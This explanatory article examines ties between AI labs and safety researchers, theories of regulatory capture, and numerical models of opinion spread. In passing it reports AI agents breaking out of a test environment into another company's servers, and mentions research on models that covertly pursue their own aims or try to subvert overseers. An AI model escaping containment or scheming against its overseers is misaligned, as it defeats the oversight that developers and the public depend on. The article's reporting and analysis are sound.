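# Influence between AI labs and AI safety researchers, and how to test for capture

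## Who are the AI labs and the safety researchers, and how are they connected?

A handful of companies, known in the field as labs, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them. The safety research community consists of researchers, non-profit organisations, funders and online forums concerned with severe risks from advanced AI, such as someone using a model to make weapons, or a model acting against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop. Its members test models for dangerous abilities, study how models work internally, design training methods and advise governments.

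Many safety researchers work for the labs. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly survey of the field, lists thirteen teams at Anthropic that work on safety or related subjects. One studies interpretability (what goes on inside a model), and another looks for faults in the company's own safety methods. Members of the safety community also helped found some of the labs. Outside researchers are those not employed by any lab, though they may still rely on one for funding, access to models or their next job.

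AI labs and safety researchers have changed each other, and observers disagree about how to judge the change. A researcher who comes to agree with a lab may have learned something from its staff and data. The agreement may also be capture, a lasting shift towards the lab's interests caused by ties to the lab rather than by evidence. Telling the two apart requires first knowing who works where and what the labs and researchers exchange.

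### How many safety researchers work at labs

The labs do not publish how many safety staff they employ. When they declined to tell Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, for an estimate. Her March 2026 column, which also ran in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, gives an estimate of 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%. Anthropic accounts for 119 of the 373.

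Glass.ai based its estimate on LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It counted generously, including bug-bounty participants and fellows on temporary contracts, but it probably missed people whose public profiles don't show what they do. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low, but none offered another. Anthropic added that all its key teams do safety work, not just one department. Arb Research's figures for late 2025 are similar. Across five labs, the share of staff on safety teams ranged from less than 1% at the lowest to less than 5% at the highest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a starker contrast from a documentary, with fewer than 200 people working on safety and more than 20,000 building artificial general intelligence, but gives no source for the film's figures.

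The fullest public tally of the rest of the field dates from September 2025. It counted roughly 620 full-time technical researchers and 490 people in policy, governance and advocacy, compared with a total of about 400 three years earlier. Its compiler found organisations partly with an AI search tool and estimated staff numbers from their websites. The tally has thin coverage of academics and Chinese groups, and it probably overcounts some broad university institutes. It also includes a few lab teams; without lab employees, the figures are about 530 technical researchers and 470 other people. It lists only 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, a third of Glass.ai's number, so such counts depend heavily on what is considered safety work.

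These counts allow a rough check on a claim by Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong. He estimates that labs employ more than half of the people in AI safety, weighted by talent, and he thinks the labs' incentives therefore influence the whole field's outlook. By headcount, the 373 people Glass.ai counted at the labs would be about 41% of technical researchers, which is an overestimate because not all of them do technical work. If the total includes policy and advocacy staff, the share falls to about 27%. The labs' share of technical staff reaches half only if one adds the teams that train models to behave well in everyday use, which Arb Research loosely puts at over 500 people across the industry. People disagree about whether those teams do safety research or product development. The available counts do not establish Habryka's figure,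 but he may still be right, since nobody has published a way of weighting by talent.

### The channels between them

| Channel | What reaches the labs | What reaches the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and departures | Skills, ideas about risk, reputation | Salaries, inside knowledge, a lab's working norms |
| Grants and equity | Goodwill | Money, and with it the donors' priorities |
| Access to models and computing | Test results, credibility | Information that outsiders cannot gather alone |
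| Training programmes | Recruits | Skills, contacts, a sense of which problems matter |
| Shared offices | Early criticism, ideas | Informal news, norms, contacts |
| Joint papers | An outside name on the results | Data, status |
| Forums | Criticism, ideas | Results, signals about research priorities |
| Board seats | Scrutiny, some power to delay | Confidential information, status |

AI labs and safety organizations hire from each other. Arb Research's list of people at Anthropic includes Holden Karnofsky and Joseph Carlsmith, who both used to work at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a leading funder of outside safety research. Staff also move between labs and bring their habits with them. John Schulman, who led alignment work at OpenAI, left for Anthropic in August 2024 and had joined Thinking Machines by February 2025, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official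 Steps Down Abruptly*.

The limits on what a lab employee may tell outsiders are contested. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, while it investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face that July. In a statement printed in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), he wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him, orally and without details, was the way he had communicated with METR. OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Scripps News), the company did not describe the breach, so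 outsiders cannot yet check either account.

Money flows mostly out of the labs, and much of it may soon come from lab shares. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Employees have pledged shares too, and Anthropic has agreed to add three for every one that its longer-serving staff donate. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, a summary of reporting by TechCrunch, names AI safety research among the likely recipients. Little of this money has moved, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Holding equity can also discourage people from criticising a lab. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging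 safety talent* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he gave up his equity so that he could criticise the company.

Access to an unreleased model depends on its developer. For an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a second version labelled "railfree", and the raw chain of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem. METR (2026) disclosed at the start of its findings that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. The lab also benefits from this arrangement. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the lab gives such access because outside assessments help to confirm safety claims, guard against blind spots and build trust.

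In November 2026 OpenAI went further and signed agreements with four organisations for embedded evaluation, in which outside assessors work inside a lab with ongoing access to its systems and staff. One of the four, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months, and OpenAI will supply model checkpoints, training data and computing power. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors but says the access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

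Training programmes shape people earlier in their careers. MATS, which began in 2021, places newcomers with established researchers for several months, and its mentors have included staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A newcomer who trains under a lab employee is likely to pick up that person's view of which problems are worth working on, and the lab gets to see how a possible recruit works.

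Constellation, in Berkeley, California, is a shared office and research network that brings lab employees and outside researchers together. It holds weekly seminars on technical research, governance and security, and in November 2025 it ran a day of talks for people in industry. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, says on Constellation's website that speaking with safety researchers there was essential to forming his views on threats and research priorities. The quotation serves as advertising, but it is also a first-hand account. Constellation also claims that some papers exist only because their authors met there.

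Joint papers are a more visible connection. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which Arb Research lists among OpenAI's work for 2025, studies whether a training method stops models from covertly pursuing aims of their own. Its first author, Bronson Schoen, worked at Apollo Research. In such collaborations, the outside researcher gets access and a prominent publication, and the lab gets an outside researcher's name on a result about its own models.

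Lab staff and outsiders argue publicly on forums, chiefly LessWrong and the more technical Alignment Forum. In 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team reported on the Alignment Forum that it had gotten poor results with sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into readable parts, and was giving them lower priority. Such a post can save other people months of work, but it can also steer the field, since a small outside group may hesitate to persist with a method that a large lab team has deprioritized.

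Board seats are the rarest channel and the only one that gives researchers formal authority in a lab. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board. He testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be held back and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for stronger non-profit control of OpenAI, calls this encouraging but notes that details of when and why are missing.

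### Clusters of opinion

Members of the community disagree about whether to use these channels at all. Those who work at labs commonly argue that somebody will build very powerful AI anyway, so cautious people should be where the models, the computing and the decisions are. Redwood Research, METR and much of the circle around Constellation stay outside the labs but develop methods that labs could adopt soon. Redwood specialises in AI control, the study of how to get useful work out of a model that may be trying to subvert its overseers. DeepMind's safety staff hold similar views. Some in this circle think that Anthropic as a whole, as distinct from its safety teams, is much less worried than they are about models with aims of their own.

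Others want development stopped. This cluster includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the campaign groups ControlAI and PauseAI, and many writers on LessWrong. They think that catastrophe is likely and that no known method would control a system more capable than its makers. On that view, safety work inside a lab lends respectability to a race that nobody should be running. Policymakers in Washington began listening to the cluster in autumn 2026. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi quotes Nate Soares of MIRI on a meeting that was arranged with one member of Congress and that about six attended.

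Wiblin takes a position between these in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. He wants employees, journalists and well-informed outsiders to object loudly when a lab behaves badly. He argues that this works because many people at the companies want to do the right thing and because managers fear losing staff. For example, he asks Anthropic's employees to oppose their company's draft federal bill, which he thinks would make it very hard for a government to halt dangerous training. His strategy requires concerned people to stay in labs and be willing to quarrel with their employer.

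A smaller group, associated in 2025 with the research institute Epoch AI and the start-up Mechanize, expected slower progress, was more hopeful about making AI safe, and worried about too much regulation.

Much of the disagreement is about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe with present methods, and whether rivals would take the place of a lab that stopped. Lab leaders are no more united than the researchers. Arb Research collected lab heads' estimates of the probability of disaster. Four range from about 2% to 25%, and a fifth is near zero.

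### Timeline

- 2010: DeepMind starts in London. Google buys it in 2014.
- 2015: Elon Musk and Sam Altman co-found OpenAI, partly in response to that purchase.
- 2021: Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI, co-founds Anthropic as a more safety-focused lab. Redwood Research and Constellation also begin.
- 2023: OpenAI announces a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI more capable than people, and promises it 20% of the company's computing, as Mint recounts. In November the board dismisses Altman. According to Transformer, 95% of staff sign a letter demanding his return, and he comes back.
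- 2024: The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resign in May and OpenAI closes it down. By August nearly half of the staff who had worked on long-term risks have left, on an estimate that Kokotajlo gave to Fortune (2024).
- July 2026: OpenAI's agents break out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's servers.
- September 2026: Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigns with a public warning about the danger of AI. Anthropic and OpenAI promise to admit embedded evaluators. Executives of six companies sign a voluntary White House accord that includes work with an independent auditor or evaluator, as described in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).
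- October 2026: OpenAI dismisses Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what embedded evaluators publish; Anthropic says this does not accurately describe all of its discussions.
- November 2026: OpenAI signs its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic's shares begin trading.

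## When is a change of view capture, and when is it learning?

The idea of capture comes from the study of government agencies that regulate business. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly to their benefit. Companies can't tax, forbid or compel, so they try to get governments to use those powers for them. A rule that keeps out new competitors is often worth more to them than a cash subsidy, which they would have to share with newcomers. A few firms with a lot at stake will organise to get such a rule, while the voters who pay for it each lose too little to bother objecting.

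Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were stricter in states where railways made shorter hauls and so competed most closely with trucks, which he took as a sign of the railways' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese describe another possible explanation in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. States with long rail hauls may have had sparser populations, so heavy trucks endangered fewer people there, and a legislature that cared only about the public might have chosen the same limits. The same difficulty arises with AI safety researchers, because a conclusion that suits a lab can also be correct.

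### Capture without bribes

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) asked why American bank regulators so often sided with banks before the crisis of 2007–2009. Some may have hoped for jobs in banking, but many seem to have sincerely believed that freer financial markets were good for the public. Kwak thinks social influences helped form that belief, and he calls this process cultural capture. Regulators tend to trust people they see as part of their own group, adopt the opinions of people whose status they admire, and avoid disappointing people they meet often.

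Kwak cites research from psychology and economics for each of these tendencies. People favour members of their own group even when an experimenter has formed the groups at random. In one bargaining game, players offered more money to opponents labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were in effect random. Supermarket cashiers' speed depended on the speed of the colleagues directly behind them, who could watch them work, but only if the cashiers often shared shifts with those colleagues. Kwak also reports that when an executive at a large financial institution mistook a bank regulator for a visitor from the new consumer protection agency, the regulator replied, "No, I'm one of you."

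Cashiers and players of bargaining games are in very different situations from officials deciding on a rule. When readers asked for proof that cultural capture happens, Kwak (2016) conceded in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that regulatory decisions always have several sufficient causes, which makes it hard to isolate one. He expects the effect to be strongest where an industry's staff resemble its regulators, the industry has high status and an admirable purpose, the two sides have many social ties, and the issues are too technical to judge easily. Labs and safety researchers meet all these conditions. They have trained together and share offices, the labs pay well and say they want to make AI safe, and few people can check a claim about an unreleased model. This makes cultural capture plausible in AI safety, but doesn't show that it has happened.

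Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, which includes Kwak's chapter, ask for much more than plausibility. They say anyone alleging capture should give an account of the public interest that critics could prove wrong, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. They compare a weak case for capture to a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard the victim quarrelling with his son a few days before the death. The police have good reason to question the son, but a court couldn't convict him on that evidence. Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring proof of intent will leave some real cases undiagnosed, but they think false diagnoses are more common.

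### What carries over to researchers

In *Preventing Economists' Capture*, Zingales (2014) extended the argument from regulators to economists who study business. Economists want data that companies own, so they need a reputation for treating their sources nicely. Outside universities, their readers are mostly business people and officials, and the best-paid outside work goes to those whose views suit business. Zingales found that papers with conclusions favourable to company managers were more likely to be published in economics journals and cited by other economists. A higher publication rate alone doesn't prove capture, since sounder papers would also be published more often. AI safety researchers face very similar pressures, since they need access to models, hope that lab staff will use their results, and may want jobs at labs.

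Zingales also draws on a model of how regulators handle doubt. If a regulator wrongly rules against a company, the company will expose the mistake, but a mistake in the company's favour may never come to light. A regulator who wants to protect her reputation will therefore favour the company in close cases. An outside researcher who tests a lab's model is in a similar position. If she raises a false alarm, the lab has the data, staff and motive to rebut her, but if she misses a danger, perhaps nobody will know until something goes wrong.

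Other parts of the theory don't transfer to researchers, who can't ban a lab's competitors or give it public money. A friendly researcher can give a lab credibility, a favourable test result or silence, any of which might influence a government. Researchers also have no public mandate. Critics can measure a regulator's conduct against the statute that sets out what she is supposed to do. For a researcher, the nearest substitute is what the evidence supports, and safety researchers disagree deeply about that. Later events may not help critics much either. As Kwak points out about bank regulation, a decision can turn out badly even if it was reasonable when officials made it.

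Intent also fits researchers poorly as a criterion. A lab can change researchers' views just by employing likeable people and inviting outsiders to lunch. Zingales adds that researchers whose conclusions please business will become the most successful even if none of them is trying to please anyone. So for researchers it makes more sense to leave intent out and ask only whether ties to the lab, rather than evidence, caused the shift. Capture is easier to allege under this definition than under Carpenter and Moss's, so the accuser has to be especially careful to show the cause.

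The pressure can also come from the other side. Zingales suggests that economists who write for the general public may cater to readers who want attacks on business. A safety researcher whose readers or donors expect alarming news has a similar incentive to supply it. A claim that this incentive has swayed a researcher needs the same kind of evidence as a claim of capture by a lab.

### Five explanations for a friendlier view

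Suppose safety researchers who used to criticise a lab now speak well of it. At least five things could explain the change, and they have different consequences for what the researchers believe, what they say and what they do once their ties to the lab end.

| Explanation | Private belief | Public statement | After the tie ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Changes when the evidence arrives | Matches belief, as far as confidentiality allows | The new view lasts until other evidence overturns it |
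| Selection | Nobody changes their mind | Individuals say what they always said, but the group sounds friendlier | Individuals stay the same; the group changes back only if critics return |
| Self-censorship | Stays critical | Friendly, vague or silent | Criticism appears, unless a contract or hope of more lab work prevents it |
| Motivated reasoning | Becomes friendlier | Matches belief | The friendlier view may fade slowly or persist |
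| Dependence | May not change; some critical views never form | Accurate about the questions studied, but silent on those that could hurt the lab | The researcher takes up questions she had avoided, if her new income doesn't depend on labs |

**New evidence.** Lab employees can read unpublished test results and see how managers respond to warnings. An outside critic may have assumed the worst about safeguards that turn out to work. But a lab largely decides what outsiders see, and someone can reason well from a flattering sample and still reach the wrong conclusion. Zingales repeats a US Treasury official's recollection that, during the financial crisis, every call from Manhattan advised buying the banks' toxic assets. All of that advice came from people in the same milieu. If researchers near a lab see a fair sample of the evidence, some of them should become more worried. Jacob Coxon's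 public warning when he left Anthropic shows that this can happen, although one resignation is little evidence of how often it does.

**Selection.** A lab may hire people who already think well of it, and its critics may leave. Funders and conference organisers can have the same effect by choosing whom to support or invite. Anyone who compares the group's opinions with those of five years ago will see a change, even though no individual has changed their mind.

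A researcher who **self-censors** has a criticism but keeps it to herself. She may have signed a non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticise the company, or she may fear losing access to it. Speaking freely can also mean losing money, as Daniel Kokotajlo said he gave up OpenAI equity to be able to do so. Silence after someone leaves is therefore weak evidence that they were content.

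**Motivated reasoning** is the tendency to give more weight to arguments whose conclusions we welcome, usually without noticing. Kwak describes how this could affect a regulator who sees her job as protecting ordinary people. Siding with the banks will make her uncomfortable if she believes that they harm those people, but the discomfort goes away if she comes to believe that free markets are good for everyone. A researcher who joins a lab after years of calling the AI race reckless has a similar reason to start seeing it as less reckless.

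A researcher whose change of view is capture will probably be sincere about it. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) cites many medical studies in which doctors said that financial incentives didn't bias them, although the researchers measured a bias. To the person doing it, motivated reasoning feels just like learning. An observer might notice that her friendlier view of the lab has spread to subjects on which she has no new information, or that she now asks for more proof of bad news about the lab than of good news. Experiments can show how strong motivated reasoning is on average, but they can't show whether a particular person is doing it.

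**Dependence** on a lab can change what a researcher works on if a finding against the lab would hurt her. Unlike self-censorship, it can keep her from forming the criticism at all. An evaluator with time for only one of two tests may choose the one her client would prefer, then report the result honestly. Her private opinion of the lab will match her report.

Readers often can't see researchers' ties to companies. Hagendorff and Meding searched almost 11,000 papers published at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2015 to 2019. Roughly 15% to 20% of the papers with purely academic authors mentioned a company in their acknowledgements, but only three of all the papers searched contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. Thanking a company doesn't mean that it influenced the result, but readers had little information for judging whether it did.

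Several of these explanations can be true of the same person. A researcher might learn something reassuring about a lab's security, keep quiet about its lobbying, and persuade herself that the lobbying hardly matters. Telling these explanations apart requires private surveys, records of what people believed before their ties to the lab began, or comparisons with people who saw the same evidence but had no ties.

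### Should dependence itself count as capture?

Some critics of lab money in safety research define capture differently. They consider a group captured once it could not survive publishing a finding that threatened its funder, even if it has never suppressed one. They compare such a group to a research institute that depends on a drug company's money and tests that company's drugs. The drugs may work and the scientists may be honest, but the institute could hardly survive reporting that a drug was useless.

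An outsider can apply this definition by reading accounts, contracts and client lists, without guessing what anybody privately believes. It also gives a warning before any harm occurs. Suppressed findings seldom become public, so people who require evidence of one before calling something capture will tend to miss the most successful suppression.

One objection is that the definition covers honest and dishonest groups alike, so meeting it doesn't show that a given report is wrong. It also covers almost everybody. A university laboratory may live on government grants, and a campaign group on donors who want AI development stopped. Both would find it hard to say publicly that their backers were mistaken. Carpenter and Moss quote a P. D. James character who says that every death would look suspicious to someone who considered only motive, and nearly every funded researcher would likewise look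 captured to someone who considered only money.

It is also hard to know in advance whether a group could criticize a lab without serious financial harm. An evaluator may have savings or other possible clients. The lab may also need the evaluator's reputation and find it embarrassing to drop the evaluator after a critical report. Some people accept the loss, as Kokotajlo said he did.

It is better to use separate words for dependence and capture. Dependence is a risk, and even if nothing has gone wrong yet, it justifies disclosure, other sources of money and a guaranteed right to publish. Capture is a change that has already happened, and anyone who alleges it should have evidence of the change and its cause. Using one word for both would either expose honest evaluators to an accusation they can't disprove or let labs reply that nothing needs fixing until someone proves misconduct.

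### Three invented cases

**A critic joins a lab and becomes less worried.** After six months, she has read the lab's incident reports and watched its monitoring system stop a model from running a dangerous command. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, she is captured only if her new view departs from the evidence and the lab deliberately caused that departure. Under the causal definition, the answer depends on why she is less worried. If she is reassured only about the safeguards she inspected, and the same reports would equally reassure independent experts, she has learned something. If she has also stopped worrying about the lab's lobbying, about which she knows nothing new, her ties to the lab are a likelier cause than evidence.

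Under the dependence-based definition, she was captured as soon as she relied on the lab's salary, before she changed her mind about anything. She would still count as captured even if the incident reports had terrified her. The definition identifies a real pressure on her, but it can't help explain why her view changed.

If an evaluator's only client is an AI lab, and its ten reports on the lab's models have found no serious fault, the dependence-based definition of capture is more useful than the causal one. It directs attention to who pays the evaluator, who approves its reports and what would happen if the contract ended. The causal definition leaves open whether the evaluator was captured, since the models may have been good.

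A run of clean reports is stronger evidence of capture the more often an independent evaluator would have found fault. Suppose an independent evaluator would find fault in 30% of its reports, and one anxious to keep the client would do so in 5%. If each report is a separate chance to find fault, the independent evaluator would produce ten clean reports in a row about 3% of the time, and the anxious one about 60% of the time. The clean record would then be about 21 times likelier from the anxious evaluator. But if the lab were so careful that an independent evaluator would also find fault in only 5% of reports, the record would be equally likely from either. Other evaluators' reports on the same models would help to show which assumption was closer to the truth.

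Suppose emails then revealed that the lab had threatened to end the contract over a critical draft, and the evaluator had softened the draft. That would come close to meeting even Carpenter and Moss's standard. We would still have to decide what to do about the evaluator. Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture, in which regulation does less good than it should but is better than none, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off without it or with a complete replacement. An evaluator that softens its language but reports every dangerous result may still be worth having, but one that certifies dangerous models as safe is worse than none, because people will rely on the certificate.

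A research community's views can shift even if no member changes their mind. If, over ten years, critics of the labs stop getting jobs and new recruits are friendlier to the labs, a government official who asks what safety researchers think will get a different answer from the one she would have got at the start, though no evidence caused the difference. A definition of capture that covers only changes in individual people's views would miss this case. Even simple numerical models of selection can show how far a group's average moves in this way.

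It therefore makes sense to apply the causal definition to groups as well as individuals, but the reason for the hiring pattern still matters. If employers avoid critics because they fear losing a lab's money or access, the community has shifted because of its ties. If the field now needs people who can run large experiments, and critics happen to have other skills, the same pattern has an innocent cause. The dependence-based definition would identify the first case from the employers' accounts, but it would miss a third, in which financially secure employers prefer people who resemble their friends at the labs. Carpenter and Moss's requirement of intent would miss the third case too.

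### Does the word "captured" attack the author and not the argument?

People often use the charge of capture to avoid engaging with an argument. Brookings' *What is regulatory capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, calls capture "a rather undisciplined political idea". If a lab employee publishes an argument that a safeguard works, and readers can check every step, her salary has no bearing on whether she is right. Calling her captured would avoid the argument. People can also avoid the arguments of labs' critics by dismissing their warnings as a bid for donations.

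Much of what safety researchers say can't be checked this way. When an evaluator reports that she tested an unreleased model and found nothing alarming, readers have to trust her judgement about which tests to run and when to stop. Her incentives matter to how far they should trust it, just as a witness's ties to a defendant matter in court. They are a reason to seek a second opinion or ask for the data, but not to conclude that the opposite of her report is true.

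A charge of capture is unfair if no evidence could count against it. Some accusers treat agreement with a lab as a sign of capture, denial of capture as another sign, and occasional criticism of the lab as a way to hide it. To make a fair charge, the accuser would have to name the tie, the view that changed and how the tie could have changed it, and say what evidence would change the accuser's own mind. Zingales makes the charge easier to consider by separating capture from corruption. He notes that economists who call regulators captured don't mean that the regulators lack integrity, and he asks his own profession to consider that ordinary incentives may have affected it in the same way.

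## How can ideas and norms passing between two groups be modelled?

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a way for a panel of experts to agree on a probability. Each expert replaces her estimate with a weighted average of all the estimates, and the panel repeats this until the estimates converge. The social psychologist John French had already described a simpler version while looking for a way to measure power in groups (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017, *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*). Researchers now use the DeGroot model to study how opinions spread. It can show what happens over time when labs and safety researchers influence each other unequally. The numbers for the two groups below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

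### Repeated averaging

Suppose each group has a single estimate of the chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. The labs start at 5% and the safety research community at 30%. An influence weight is the share of a group's next view that it takes from the other group's present view. The labs put a weight of 0.05 on the community, the community puts 0.20 on the labs, and each group puts the rest on its own view. In every round:

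new lab view = 0.95 × lab view + 0.05 × community view

new community view = 0.20 × lab view + 0.80 × community view

After one round the labs are at 6.25% and the community is at 25%. The gap between them shrinks by a quarter each round, so after ten rounds it is less than 1.5 percentage points. Both groups are approaching 10%.

A weighted average of the two views that stays the same from round to round gives that figure without calculating every round. If the labs' share in this average is *s* and the community's is 1 − *s*, then after a round the labs' old view makes up 0.95*s* + 0.20(1 − *s*) of the average. This must equal *s*, so 0.05*s* = 0.20(1 − *s*), and *s* is 0.8. The average is therefore 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. The two views keep getting closer while the average stays the same, so they must meet at 10%. Proskurnikov and Tempo call the groups' long-run shares of influence,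 here 0.8 and 0.2, social power.

The asymmetry of influence is the labs' long-run share divided by the community's, here 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. A value of 1 would mean equal influence, and a value below 1 would mean the community had more. In this example, the community moves down 20 points and the labs move up 5, so the ratio of these distances is also 4.

If both groups doubled the weight they put on each other, the gap would halve every round, but they would still meet at 10%. More seminars and shared offices might therefore bring agreement sooner without changing what the groups agree on. That would change only if the ratio between the two weights changed.

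The same arithmetic works for norms if people can express them as numbers. If labs thought two weeks of safety testing before a release was enough and the community wanted twelve, both would end up at four weeks under the same weights.

High asymmetry isn't evidence of capture, because the calculation doesn't depend on the true risk. The groups would converge on 10% whether the real chance of catastrophe was 1% or 60%. If the labs had better evidence, the community would be right to give their view more weight, and it would be learning from them when it moved from 30% to 10%.

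People who talk to both groups can have more influence than either group. Proskurnikov and Tempo give an example of three people in a line. The middle person gives all three views equal weight, and each of the others averages her own view with the middle person's. If they keep doing this, their views converge on a weighted average in which the middle person's initial view counts for 3/7 and each of the others' counts for 2/7. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) explains that a person's influence depends on who listens to her and how influential those listeners are. A funder or a shared office that connects labs with outside researchers could be in the same position as the middle person.

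However, averaging has the odd consequence that the further someone's view is from everyone else's, the more it shifts them. If the community announced an estimate of 80% instead of 30%, the common view would be 20% instead of 10%. *Rethinking the Micro-Foundation of Opinion Dynamics* (2019) criticises the DeGroot model for this, because one person could move a whole group to any extreme by moving her own opinion far enough. In practice, labs might well ignore an estimate they found absurd.

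The same paper proposes that people adopt the weighted median, which is the middle view after counting each view according to its weight. Each group in the example puts more than half its weight on itself, so under this rule neither would ever change its view, although the same weights lead to full agreement under the other rule. Anyone who uses such a model to forecast what labs and researchers will believe therefore needs evidence about how people combine opinions, as well as about whom they listen to.

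### Groups that stay tied to their starting views

Labs and safety researchers have talked for years without agreeing, which the DeGroot model can't easily explain. In the 1990s Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen changed the model so that people could remain partly tied, or anchored, to a starting view:

next view = λ × weighted average of present views + (1 − λ) × starting view

λ measures how open a group is to influence. If λ is 1, the group follows the DeGroot model, and if λ is 0, it never leaves its starting view. If λ is 0.5, the starting view gets half the weight each time the group updates.

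Commercial incentives could anchor a lab, because its managers have to satisfy investors and keep up with competitors whatever they hear from safety researchers. Donors who expect alarming news could anchor researchers in the same way. A good argument that nobody has answered could also anchor researchers, so anchoring isn't always a fault.

With the same starting views and influence weights as before, the final views depend heavily on who is anchored:

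| Who is half anchored | Labs end at | Community ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 10% | 10% |
| Labs only | 5% | 5% |
| Community only | 30% | 30% |
| Both groups | 6% | 26% |

If only the labs are anchored, both groups end up at 5%. The community keeps moving towards the labs until the two views are equal. The labs' next view is then half their present view and half 5%, so it stops changing only when it reaches 5%. If only the community is anchored, both groups end up at 30% for the same reason. The labs still give the community's view a weight of only 0.05, but nothing pulls them back to 5%.

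The strength of a one-sided anchor affects only how quickly the groups get there. If the labs were just 1% anchored, both groups would first come together near 10% and then drift down, with their distance from 5% halving about every 87 rounds. If a round stood for a year, they would take longer than a human lifetime to get close to 5%.

When both groups are anchored, they never agree, so their shares can't be measured from a common view. Proskurnikov and Tempo describe Friedkin's solution, which is to average the weight of each starting view across everyone's final views. In the last row of the table, this gives the labs 0.56 and the community 0.44, an asymmetry of only about 1.3, even though the community has moved four points and the labs one. Where disagreement lasts, it is best to report the distances moved as well as the asymmetry.

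Proskurnikov and Tempo report that experiments have supported the Friedkin–Johnsen model in small and medium-sized groups. *Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents* (2016) cites evidence that groups usually fail to agree because some members are stubborn, and less often because they have too little contact. If the same is true of labs and safety researchers, meeting more often would do little to end their disagreement.

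### How an average can change when nobody changes their mind

Both models keep the members of each group fixed, but hiring moves people between them. In a hypothetical group of 100 safety researchers, half put the risk at 5% and half at 25%, for an average of 15%. If the labs hire 30 of the less worried researchers and 10 of the more worried ones, the average estimate is 10% among the 40 who join labs and 18.3% among the 60 who remain outside.

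A survey a year later would find lab employees 8.3 points less worried than outsiders, even though working at a lab had not made any of them less worried.

Now suppose that journalists and officials hear three times as much from each lab employee as from each outsider, perhaps because labs have press offices and their staff have worked on famous models. The average view that the public hears falls from 15% to (3 × 40 × 10% + 60 × 18.3%) / (3 × 40 + 60), or about 12.8%, although nobody has changed their mind.

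This fall requires both uneven hiring and uneven attention. If the labs had hired 20 researchers of each kind, the audible average would have stayed at 15% however much attention those researchers received. With the original uneven hiring, the audible average would instead rise to about 16.8% if confidentiality rules meant that the public heard only a third as much from each lab employee as from each outsider. The field would then sound more worried than it was.

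### Biased evidence in an honest community

People in the DeGroot model don't consider the evidence behind each other's opinions. Philosophers and economists who study network epistemology, or how connections between people affect their beliefs, usually model people as sharing test results instead. In a model popularised by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, each researcher tests whichever of two options, such as two treatments for a disease, she thinks is better. She then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, to update her belief based on her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to. These communities often find the better treatment, but a chance run of poor results can make everyone abandon it too early.

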